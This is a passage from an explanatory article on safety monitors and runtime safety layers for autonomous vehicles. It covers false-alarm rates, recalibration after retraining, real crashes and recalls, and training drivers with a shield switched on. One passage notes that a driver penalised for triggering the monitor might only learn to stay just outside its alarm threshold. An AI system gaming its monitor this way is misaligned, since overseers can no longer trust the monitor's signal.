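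Pr(violation | *c*, *ξ*) = σ(*θ*<sub>c</sub> · *ξ*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

Here *ξ* is a list of numbers describing the context, and *θ*<sub>c</sub> is a list of weights for that driver. To learn the weights, the program repeatedly picks a context and a driver, runs the car in simulation and records whether the car broke the rule.

Suppose that only rain matters, measured by *r* from 0 (dry) to 1 (heavy). Let *z* be −5 + 4*r* for the first driver, so that its violation probability rises from 0.7% on a dry road to 27% in heavy rain. Let *z* be −4 + *r* for the second, so that its probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. The monitor uses the first driver until *r* reaches one third, then the second. If the developer accepts a violation probability of no more than 3%, the monitor uses the fallback in heavy rain.

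Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report that their monitor improved safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios, compared with methods that ignore context. They also prove a limit on how much worse the learned monitor can be than the best one of the same form. The proof holds only if the formula fits the drivers' real behaviour, and it does not show that the best such monitor is safe enough.

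### How many errors they catch

Yatbaz and colleagues published one of the most recent evaluations in October 2026. They tested a learned activation monitor on CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar data, using recorded drives from the public NuScenes dataset. They counted an error when CenterPoint failed to place a road user within 3 metres of its true position, and considered only a corridor ahead of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained at least one error.

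For each frame, the monitor condenses the activations of two layers into summary statistics, such as the average and maximum of each channel. A small network reads these summaries for the latest four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of an error. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the monitor caught 66% of the frames with errors and raised an alarm on 37% of the correct ones. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms:

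| Frames with errors that the monitor catches | Correct frames that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |
| 99% | 92–95% | 16% |

The last column follows from the number of frames of each kind in the test. If alarms were raised at random, 15% of them would be real. When the monitor catches nearly every error, its alarms are real only slightly more often than that. A car could not brake for this many alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor only alongside other evidence.

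These percentages don't measure coverage, because CenterPoint might misplace a parked car without affecting the drive, while a single missed pedestrian could lead to a crash.

Earlier evaluations also found many false alarms. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which neurons are on and which are off. The traffic-sign network misclassified about 3.3% of images, but the monitor flagged about 32.9% in its strictest setting, so at least about nine in ten alarms were on correct classifications.

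Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, compared an input monitor, an output monitor and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. They built 79 test sets containing unfamiliar, damaged or manipulated images, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random alarms. In one test the network knew German traffic signs, and the monitors had to detect Belgian ones:

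| Monitor reads | Belgian signs missed | German signs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 49% | 50% |
| Activations | 11% | 61% |
| Outputs | 0% | 99% |

The input monitor did about as well as chance, and the output monitor flagged almost everything. On ordinary German signs, adding any of the monitors made the whole system worse. On a scale where 1 is a perfect system and 0 is a random one, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that cancelled the classifier's suspicious outputs.

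The benchmark used a small, simple classifier and individual images instead of video, so its figures may not apply to a modern car. But it shows that a monitor can do well in its developers' tests and badly in someone else's. The later survey by Ferreira and colleagues also finds conflicting results across the field and no agreement on which layer or method to use.

### What happens when the weights change

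Retraining can make the recorded boxes meaningless even if the network's outputs stay the same. Training doesn't determine which neuron takes which role. Suppose the two neurons in the earlier example exchange roles after retraining, and the next layer's weights change to match. The network's output is then the same as before for every input.

A class A input that used to produce (0.40, 0.48) now produces (0.48, 0.40), which is outside the box. The same happens to all nine training inputs, so the monitor rejects them all. With the old weights it accepted all nine, because the boxes were built to enclose them. The unfamiliar input that used to produce (0.48, 0.35) now produces (0.35, 0.48), and the monitor accepts it.

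Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the old weights and usually changes them less drastically. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measured how fine-tuning language models affects monitors that are left unchanged. It uses the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

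The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. In nearly 14% of cases it fell below 0.70, which the study counts as unusable. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time, did not make any monitor unusable. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for monitors that detect personal information, compared with 8% for monitors that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

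The study also tested a repair that needs no labelled data. It runs the same inputs through the old and new models, then calculates a conversion from the new activations to the old ones. The unchanged monitor then uses the converted activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

An autonomous-vehicle developer could run recorded trips through both versions of a network in the same way, but the repair might not be enough. The language-model monitors detect properties of the request, and a request that contains personal information still contains it after the model is updated. A monitor like the one for CenterPoint instead predicts the network's errors, and retraining changes which inputs cause them. Even a perfect conversion would only restore the monitor's ability to recognise situations where the old network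 failed.

Neither Yatbaz and colleagues nor the 2021 benchmark tested a monitor on successive versions of the same network, so their results do not show how much accuracy a driving monitor would lose after an update.

### Which monitors need recalibration

Retraining the network does not change an input monitor that uses only image statistics. If developers retrain the runway network on images taken at dusk, the old brightness limits may still flag dusk images that the new network handles well. Recalculating the limits from the new training data would fix this. The monitor would also miss new errors that retraining causes on ordinary daylight images, even with recalculated limits.

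Some monitors depend on the network even though they read only the image. Vardal and colleagues trained their monitor on labels based on one classifier's accuracy. Suppose retraining raises the classifier's accuracy in a certain haze from 60% to 85%. The old monitor will still slow the car, although this is no longer necessary. If accuracy in a certain blur falls from 75% to 35%, the monitor will let the car drive normally when it should stop. The researchers' development process therefore includes rebuilding the monitors after retraining.

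The monitor for several learned drivers has an advantage here because each driver has its own weights in the formula. If developers retrain one driver, they need new trials for it but can keep the estimates for the others, provided the conditions are the same. Until they run those trials, the monitor may keep avoiding the retrained driver in rain even if it has become good there, or keep choosing it on dry roads even if it has become worse.

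To recalibrate an activation monitor, developers run the training data through the new network, record the activations again and set a new threshold using separate data. This can take very little computing time. Henzinger and colleagues' program built the boxes from 60,000 images of handwritten digits in less than three minutes on a laptop.

Developers also need to check the threshold each time they retrain a learned monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues trained theirs three times, changing only the random seed. With the same threshold, the share of errors caught had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across the runs. A better driving network may make this check harder, because it makes fewer errors that developers can use to train and test the monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues had 3,040 frames with errors for training. If the network had made a tenth as many errors, the same recordings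 would have yielded only about 300.

*Into the Unknown* (2020) describes a system that can adapt the monitor or retrain the network during operation. Its target for the monitor's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90%. Making these changes during operation could keep the monitor and the network better matched, but the car would then no longer have the same safety layer that developers tested before release.

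### Why monitors are often learned, and what this costs

A braking rule based on distance is easy to verify, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and that the two may call for different responses. A camera image contains that information, but nobody can write a simple rule for pixel values that detects when a network has missed a pedestrian. Developers therefore train a program on data to recognize the warning signs.

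Part of the monitor may still be simple. Checking whether activations are inside a box only requires comparing numbers, and engineers could prove that the code does this correctly. But the proof would not show that the network's output is wrong when activations are outside the box, or correct when they are inside it.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that every alarm is genuine once no further example of a known class would enlarge the boxes. A developer cannot establish this condition for every situation a car could meet on public roads. Even if it held, the monitor could miss an error whose activations fell inside a box.

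The monitor for CenterPoint is even harder to verify, because its final part is a network with 418,817 weights. That network is small enough to run in about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but engineers cannot inspect it line by line. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a very simple safety layer may be perfect, but their argument cannot apply to this monitor because it has known misses.

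Learned monitors can share the driving network's blind spots too, because developers often train both on the same data. If the people who labelled the images overlooked many pedestrians in dark clothing, the network would learn to ignore such pedestrians, and the monitor would learn to treat this as correct. The monitor would then raise no alarm when the network missed one.

A developer can keep a learned monitor out of the part of the safety layer that needs verification. For example, the monitor could lower the car's top speed when it detects a possible error, but be unable to switch off a verified braking rule. If retraining made the monitor unreliable, the car might drive too slowly or lose some early warnings. The braking rule would work as before, as long as its distance measurements did not come from the retrained network.

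## Which failures the safety layer mitigates, misses or causes

A correct alarm prevents a crash only if the car still has room to respond and the fallback is the right response. In some failures, nothing is in the car's way, so a monitor that looks for imminent collisions raises no alarm. The table compares eight types of failure.

| Failure | Information the safety layer needs | Can it act in time? | How retraining may change the frequency |
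|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command, with the obstacle visible to an independent sensor | Distance and closing speed | Usually, if the car can still stop | Often falls, because these errors are common enough to appear in training data |
| Object missed by both the driver and the safety layer | A measurement that neither system has | No | Falls if the driver learns to detect the object, but can rise if the layer uses the driver's perception |
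| Wrong prediction of another road user | Where the other road user could go, as well as where it is now | Sometimes, but often only after the prediction has proved wrong | Rises or falls, possibly in many situations at once |
| Hazard recognised too late to brake | Where someone could be hidden, before anyone appears | It can soften the impact but not prevent it | Rises if the driver learns to go faster or leave less room |
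| Traffic-rule breach without an imminent collision | The rule and the facts it depends on, such as flashing lights | Yes, but a collision monitor does not react | Rises or falls without affecting the crash rate at first |
| Unnecessary stopping | Whether the way is clear and whether stopping is safe | The layer may itself be the cause | Rises if the driver becomes more hesitant, or bold enough to trigger alarms |
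| Wrong behaviour after a crash | What the car hit, and whether someone is under it | Yes, if the car stays where it is | Hard to measure, because crashes are rare in the data |
| Software or timing fault | Whether commands are recent and arrive on time | Yes, if the fallback can run without the failed part | Rises if the new network needs more computing time |

Coverage leaves out most rule breaches and needless stops, as well as injuries a car causes by moving after a first impact. All of these could become more common after an update while coverage stayed the same.

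### Too late to brake in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 0.4 seconds later, but the software did not recognize that she was crossing. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would move along the next lane.

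The NTSB found in its final report that Uber's software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

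After one second, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. But an emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and one second later the car would normally be even closer. It would therefore brake up to its limits only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because the other road user had moved away.

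A simplified calculation gives an idea of what the delay cost. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and recognises the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is 24 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop, so it will hit her even if it brakes immediately. If braking starts after a delay of *t* seconds, the speed at impact is

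*v* = √(20² − 2 × 7 × (24 − 20*t*)).

| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 8 m/s (18 mph) |
| Full braking after half a second | 14 m/s (32 mph) |
| Braking at once, but building up at 5 m/s³ | 16 m/s (35 mph) |
| Full braking after one second | 19 m/s (41 mph) |

In this example, the limit on how fast braking could build up worsens the outcome more than a half-second delay does, because the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The real car had slowed slightly for a planned right turn and hit the woman at 39 mph.

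With the gradual build-up, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 42 metres to stop. The one-second suppression adds another 20, so the software would have to recognise the danger 62 metres away, or 3.1 seconds before impact. The first radar detection corresponds to a distance of 112 metres, so the sensors gave enough warning. The software lost that time because its classifications and predictions kept changing.

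The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but it was inactive while Uber's system drove. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the Volvo system's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash. Uber later changed its software to use an object's earlier positions when predicting its path, and to brake automatically even when braking could only reduce the impact.

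### Wrong predictions and hidden pedestrians

A separate monitor that ignored the software's predictions and checked only the car's own path would also have had little time. Suppose the path is 3 metres wide, including a safety margin, and a pedestrian walks across it at 1.5 metres per second. She enters the path one second before she reaches its centre, where the car would hit her, so the car must stop within the distance it would cover in one second at its current speed. If the brakes act instantly and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, it can do so only at 14 metres per second (31 mph) or less. If they take half a second to respond, the limit is 7 metres per second (16 mph).

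To brake earlier, the monitor must make its own predictions. If it predicted that anyone near the road might step out at any moment, it would slow the car beside many people waiting on the pavement. A narrower prediction avoids these false interventions but can be wrong in the same way as the driver's.

In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, the driverless-taxi company then owned by General Motors, hit a bus in San Francisco after failing to predict the bus's movement correctly. Cruise said the problem concerned "prediction of the unique movements of articulated vehicles" (The Truth About Cars, *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*). The two sections of an articulated bus can move in different directions, so a prediction based on one section may be wrong for the other. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest part of the bus avoids this error, although it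 may have less time to brake.

Retraining can make prediction failures more or less common. A network that classifies more individual images correctly may still change its classification of the same object more often. In Tempe, such reclassifications led the software to ignore the pedestrian's movement. A test of average classification accuracy might not have revealed this problem.

A car cannot use a person's movement to predict where they will go while a parked vehicle hides them. In the Santa Monica case, where an SUV hid the child, Waymo reported that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, which would have removed about seven eighths of its kinetic energy. The collision still counts as a failure in measuring coverage, but the braking may well have prevented a serious injury. If a retrained driver passed parked cars faster, the car would hit harder whenever the same braking came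 too late to avoid a collision.

### Objects that both systems miss

The SUV blocks cameras and lidar alike, so using different sensors does not make the child behind it visible. Some conditions also affect both kinds of sensor. In *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, Campbell (July 2026) reported a recall at another robotaxi company. Smoke can hide an object from a camera and scatter lidar pulses, so it could disable both a driver and a safety layer that otherwise rarely fail together.

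Rare conditions of this kind can account for most of the objects that both systems miss. Suppose a car meets pedestrians ten million times, including 1,000 times in smoke. In clear air, the learned driver misses one in 1,000 and the safety layer misses one in 100. In smoke, each misses half of them. Within each condition, one system's miss does not make the other's more likely.

| | Clear air | Smoke | Total |
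|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 9,999,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Driver misses the pedestrian | About 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Both miss the pedestrian | About 100 | 250 | 350 |

Smoke is present in only one encounter in 10,000, but it accounts for over 70% of double misses, where the driver and the safety layer both miss. If retraining halved the driver's misses in clear air, double misses would fall only from 350 to 300, and the share of the driver's misses that the safety layer also misses would rise from 3.3% to 5.5%. If retraining instead reduced the driver's misses in smoke from 500 to 100, double misses would fall from 350 to 150. The second update would prevent four times as many double misses as the first, although it would fix only 400 of the driver's errors rather than 5,000.

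A test set drawn at random from ordinary driving would barely show the second improvement, because only about ten of every 100,000 encounters would be in smoke. Developers therefore need extra tests in conditions likely to affect both systems, but must weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

If the safety layer relies on the learned driver's perception network, retraining can cause both to miss the same hazard, even in clear weather with every sensor working. As Ferreira and colleagues note, people can also deliberately alter objects or road markings to make a network fail, which is another reason for the safety layer to sense the road independently.

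A safety layer with independent sensors still has to identify objects and determine how the car should respond. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. A layer that brakes only for solid obstacles might classify the water as a clear, flat surface, so a second sensor would not help unless the layer also had a rule for water.

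Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This protects the car whatever the driver's weights are, provided the forecasts and maps are good enough. It also reduces service, because the cars must avoid some roads that turn out to be dry.

### A software update and the school bus

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest public example of a software update causing a fault in driverless cars. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault appeared only with the software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After a car stopped for a school bus, the new software could treat the car as being in the bus's way and needing to move on.

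The new prediction method caused an older feature to act at the wrong time. A safety layer that uses the learned driver's predictions can fail in the same way, even if its own code is unchanged and passed every test with the old predictions. Waymo did not say whether the change to the prediction method involved retraining.

The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents had become more frequent and found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

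In these incidents, an emergency brake would have acted only if a child had stepped in front of the car. Waymo wrote in its filing that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions still worked. But the law requires drivers to stop before any child appears, because a child may come out from behind the bus too late for a car to brake. To enforce that rule, the safety layer has to recognise the bus, its flashing lights and its stop arm. It then has plenty of time, since the car only has to remain stationary.

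Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had told NHTSA of five more illegal school bus passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Reuters reported in *The Straits Times* that NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

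The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The car stopped for the school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the worker, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The worker served as a second check on the car's perception, and the wrong answer ended a correct stop.

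When workers answer questions sent by the car, retraining the driver can change how well this check works, because the car sends different questions. Suppose the car sends 1,000 questions a day and workers answer 1% of them wrongly. If the new driver can handle the easy cases and sends only the hardest 200, the workers may get 4% of those wrong. They would then make 8 errors a day instead of 10, even though their error rate had quadrupled. A developer who assumed the error rate would stay at 1% would predict only 2 errors a day.

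### When avoiding one hazard creates another

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

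A safety layer that detects a slow vehicle ahead but misses the lane closure beside it may steer the car around the vehicle and between the cones, among construction workers or equipment. Braking in the car's own lane would avoid this but might cause a rear-end collision. To choose between the two, the layer needs to detect the construction zone, the vehicle ahead and the traffic behind.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. It improved how the cars recognised and prioritised construction zones, and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The lower speed leaves more room to stop if the detection is correct, even when the car is still uncertain, but delays the trip somewhat if the detection is false.

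The filing covers software going back to March 2022, so it does not link the fault to a particular update, and neither does the one about flooding. But seven cars making a similar error on one day shows how driverless fleets differ from human drivers. When all the cars run the same software, a weakness can affect every car that reaches the same situation. Retraining can therefore add or remove a failure in thousands of cars at once.

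### Moving after the impact

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (Autoblog, 2023).

Cruise's collision detection subsystem determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over after a crash, based on where the impact occurred, how severe it seemed and who was involved. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise says the software misclassified one collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

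Pulling over normally reduces the risk of another vehicle hitting a stopped car. Here the car pulled over as designed, but this was the wrong choice in the situation. Before moving the car, the subsystem needed to determine whether a person might be under or against it. When this is uncertain, staying still usually seems better, although a car stopped in a busy lane endangers others.

Coverage, as defined, ignores everything after the first impact, so a car that had stayed still after hitting the pedestrian would have the same coverage as the car that dragged her. Terrosi and colleagues also ended each simulated trip at the first crash, so their experiment could not have revealed faults in how a car behaves after a crash.

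Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the subsystem so that the car would have stayed still in this incident. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Developers must therefore simulate crashes, including what the car does afterwards.

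The recalled subsystem had been in Cruise's driverless software for two years. A fault like this can matter more after the driver is retrained, even if the fault itself hasn't changed. For example, a retrained driver that swerves instead of braking in a straight line will hit things with a different part of the car. If the subsystem's response depends on the location of the impact, the car may then pull over in cases where it previously stayed still.

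NHTSA had already been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. According to NHTSA's closing summary, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five. Many of the other 1,108 conflicts might have ended harmlessly without any intervention, so these figures don't show how many collisions the safety layer prevented.

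### Late commands and frozen outputs

A retrained network may choose the right action but take longer to compute it. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 2 metres in an extra tenth of a second. If the control software repeats the last command while it waits, the car may continue to accelerate when it should already be braking.

The safety layer can detect when the driver has stopped responding to new sensor data by checking the timestamp of the data behind each command. Checking when the command was produced is not enough, because the driver could keep producing new commands from an old image. A signal that the driver's computer is running is also not enough, since a small program could keep sending it after the planning software had stopped.

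According to the NTSB, a sensor or system fault in Uber's test cars could make the automated system switch off suddenly, sound an alert and return control to the operator. A driverless car has no operator, so its safety layer needs a fallback that works without the failed component. The distance the car travels while the fallback takes over adds to its stopping distance.

Developers can measure computing time without waiting for crashes, but they need to check the slowest cases as well as the average. Suppose the old network always takes 80 milliseconds, while the new one usually takes 60 but takes 150 in crowded scenes. The new one is faster on average but could miss a 100-millisecond deadline at a busy crossing, where a delay is likely to matter most.

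### Braking when nothing is wrong

Terrosi and colleagues divide a car's possible situations into four kinds: the learned driver needs no help and gets none, the safety layer prevents a crash, the car crashes despite the layer, or the layer intervenes when the driver would have coped alone. Retraining changes the probability of all four. Counting only the crashes that the layer prevents or fails to prevent therefore omits false interventions, which are an important part of its effect.

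False interventions can cause crashes because following drivers do not expect them. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its gap in seconds is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. At 20 metres per second, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 20 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 30 metres before braking and hits the one in front. Terrosi and colleagues note that such rear-end collisions have been frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles.

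The earlier formula for the crash rate therefore needs another term. Let *f* be the number of false interventions per kilometre and *r* the probability that one of them causes a crash. Then

crash rate = *h* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × *r*,

where *h* is again the number of hazards per kilometre and *c* the coverage.

Making the monitor more sensitive usually raises both *c* and *f*. The invented figures below are for one million kilometres, with one in every 500 false interventions causing a crash. They compare a driver that creates 100 hazards with a better one that creates 20.

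| Monitor setting | Coverage | False interventions | Crashes with 100 hazards | Crashes with 20 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late | 60% | 500 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Medium | 80% | 5,000 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Brakes early | 90% | 20,000 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 2 + 40 = 42 |

Medium braking is best for the first driver and late braking is best for the second. Changing from late to medium braking prevents another fifth of the hazards from becoming crashes, but false interventions cause 9 more crashes per million kilometres. The change therefore reduces total crashes only if the driver creates more than 45 hazards per million kilometres. A threshold that suited the old driver can be wrong for the new one even if coverage at each setting has not changed.

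Weighting crashes by severity can change the choice again. If the developer considers a crash from behind only one fifth as harmful as the others, early braking scores 10 + 8 = 18 with the first driver, compared with 22 for the medium setting. This weighting is a value judgement as well as an engineering estimate. A motorcyclist behind the car risks much worse injury than someone in a lorry.

Stopping can cause harm even when no other vehicle hits the car. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. If a safety layer responds to every unfamiliar situation by stopping, one citywide event can stop many cars at once, and they may then block emergency vehicles or one another.

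Frequent false interventions put pressure on developers to weaken the safety layer. They may raise its threshold, let the driver ignore it, or require an alarm to persist before the car brakes. If a monitor runs ten times a second and waits for three further alarms, braking starts 0.3 seconds later, in which time a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres. This delay may be an acceptable way to filter out isolated sensor errors. Uber's one-second suppression applied when the software had detected an emergency, and a car at the same speed travels 20 metres in that time.

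A safer way to reduce false interventions is to brake mildly during the extra time. Suppose the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared during a one-second check. From 20 metres per second, it slows to 18 and travels 19 metres instead of 20. It then needs 23.1 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, instead of 28.6, so its total stopping distance falls from 48.6 to 42.1 metres. If the alarm proves false, the driver behind has only had to respond to gentle braking.

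Retraining may increase false interventions even when it makes the driver safer. Suppose a monitor brakes hard whenever the car is less than two seconds from a collision. The old driver, closing on a slower car at 10 metres per second, changes lanes when it is 40 metres away. That is four seconds from a collision, so the monitor does not intervene. The retrained driver steers more precisely and waits until it is 18 metres away. It would complete the manoeuvre safely, but the monitor brakes because only 1.8 seconds remain, possibly while the car is between two lanes.

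In the example with the medium setting, suppose such a driver creates 50 hazards per million kilometres instead of 100, but doubles false interventions to 10,000. With coverage still at 80%, 10 hazards become crashes and false interventions cause another 20. The total is 30, the same as before the update, because crashes from the safety layer's extra braking cancel the benefit of halving the hazards.

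A monitor could avoid the unnecessary braking by using the planned path to confirm that the car is about to change lanes. But it would then have to assess whether the learned driver will follow the plan and whether the next lane is clear. The developer could instead penalise the learned driver during training for manoeuvres that trigger the monitor. The driver might then leave more room, or it might only learn to stay just outside the alarm threshold.

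## Training the driver with the safety layer switched on

A developer can try to fit the driver to its safety layer by leaving the layer on during training. Researchers have mostly studied this with reinforcement learning, where the driver's actions determine what happens next. A driver that only copies recordings of human driving takes no actions during training, so the layer would have nothing to correct.

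### What the learning algorithm records

In the earlier wall example, a car is 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, and the shield makes it brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder. Suppose the driver proposes to hold its speed. The learning algorithm stores the situation, an action, the reward and the next situation, and uses many such records to estimate which actions pay off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, list what the algorithm stores in each training arrangement. For the car, the records would be:

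| Arrangement | What the car does | Action in the record | Outcome in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield until after training | Holds its speed | Hold speed | Whatever follows, including a crash |
| Shield corrects silently | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Hold speed | The safe result of braking |
| Shield corrects, with a penalty | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Hold speed | The safe result of braking, minus a penalty |
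| Correction serves as an example | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² | The safe result of braking |

Without a shield, the algorithm learns that holding speed leads to a crash, but such crashes are acceptable only in a simulator. When the shield silently corrects the driver's proposals, it turns holding speed, accelerating and braking at 3 metres per second squared into the same command. The record therefore pairs all three proposals with the same safe outcome. This gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one, so the driver may never learn to brake for the wall.

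A penalty restores the difference. A common choice grows with the square of the correction:

reward = task reward − *w* (*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*<sub>act</sub>)²,

where the developer chooses the weight *w*. Holding speed now costs 36*w*, braking at 3 costs 9*w* and braking at 5 costs only *w*. The algorithm can therefore improve the driver step by step until the shield has nothing left to correct.

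Storing the corrected action avoids the false pairing, but the algorithm then gets no information about the driver's own mistake. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested the effect using a simulated pendulum that a moving cart had to keep upright. They trained networks with two algorithms for a million steps each and ran them from 1,000 starting states. Each run lasted 500 steps unless the network proposed an action from which the fallback could not guarantee recovery, which ended the run. The networks that had learned from the fallback's actions proposed such an action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those that had learned from their own mistakes, with a penalty for each, never did.

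### Part of the environment or part of the driver

The training algorithm can treat the shield as part of the environment and learn its effects only from observed outcomes, or it can treat the shield as the driver's last step and calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for shields that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

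They prove that the best achievable performance is the same either way. For some algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, the training updates are also identical. The two treatments differ for algorithms that output a single command in each situation.

If the shield is part of the driver, the algorithm calculates that changing the proposal from holding speed to braking at 3 has no effect on the car, so the training signal for braking harder is exactly zero. If the shield is instead part of the environment, the algorithm estimates the value of each proposal from data. A perfect estimate would also show no difference between the two proposals, but errors in a real estimate can keep the driver learning.

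Markgraf and colleagues tested both treatments on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering a small robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven networks per setting. With a single-command algorithm and no penalty, treating the shield as part of the environment gave clearly better scores on every task except the pendulum. The drone, for example, averaged −49 instead of −66, where 0 would be perfect. When the shield was part of the driver, several training runs failed to find a good solution.

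Penalising corrections changed the ranking. The best version with the shield inside the driver then matched or beat the penalised version with the shield in the environment on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

These results may not carry over to an emergency brake, which replaces the driver's command completely instead of choosing the closest safe one. Hamilton and colleagues found that layers that switch to a backup controller at the last moment were better for training than layers that make small corrections earlier. They think late switching lets the driver gather more varied experience.

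### Drivers that rely on the shield

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how networks perform once the shield is removed. They trained networks to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight, five networks per setting, and tested them from 100 starting points. A perfect tracking score was 250. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure of eight, so the drone could not follow the whole path with the shield on.

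| Training | Score with the shield | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No shield, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210 | 222 |
| Shield, correction penalty with weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

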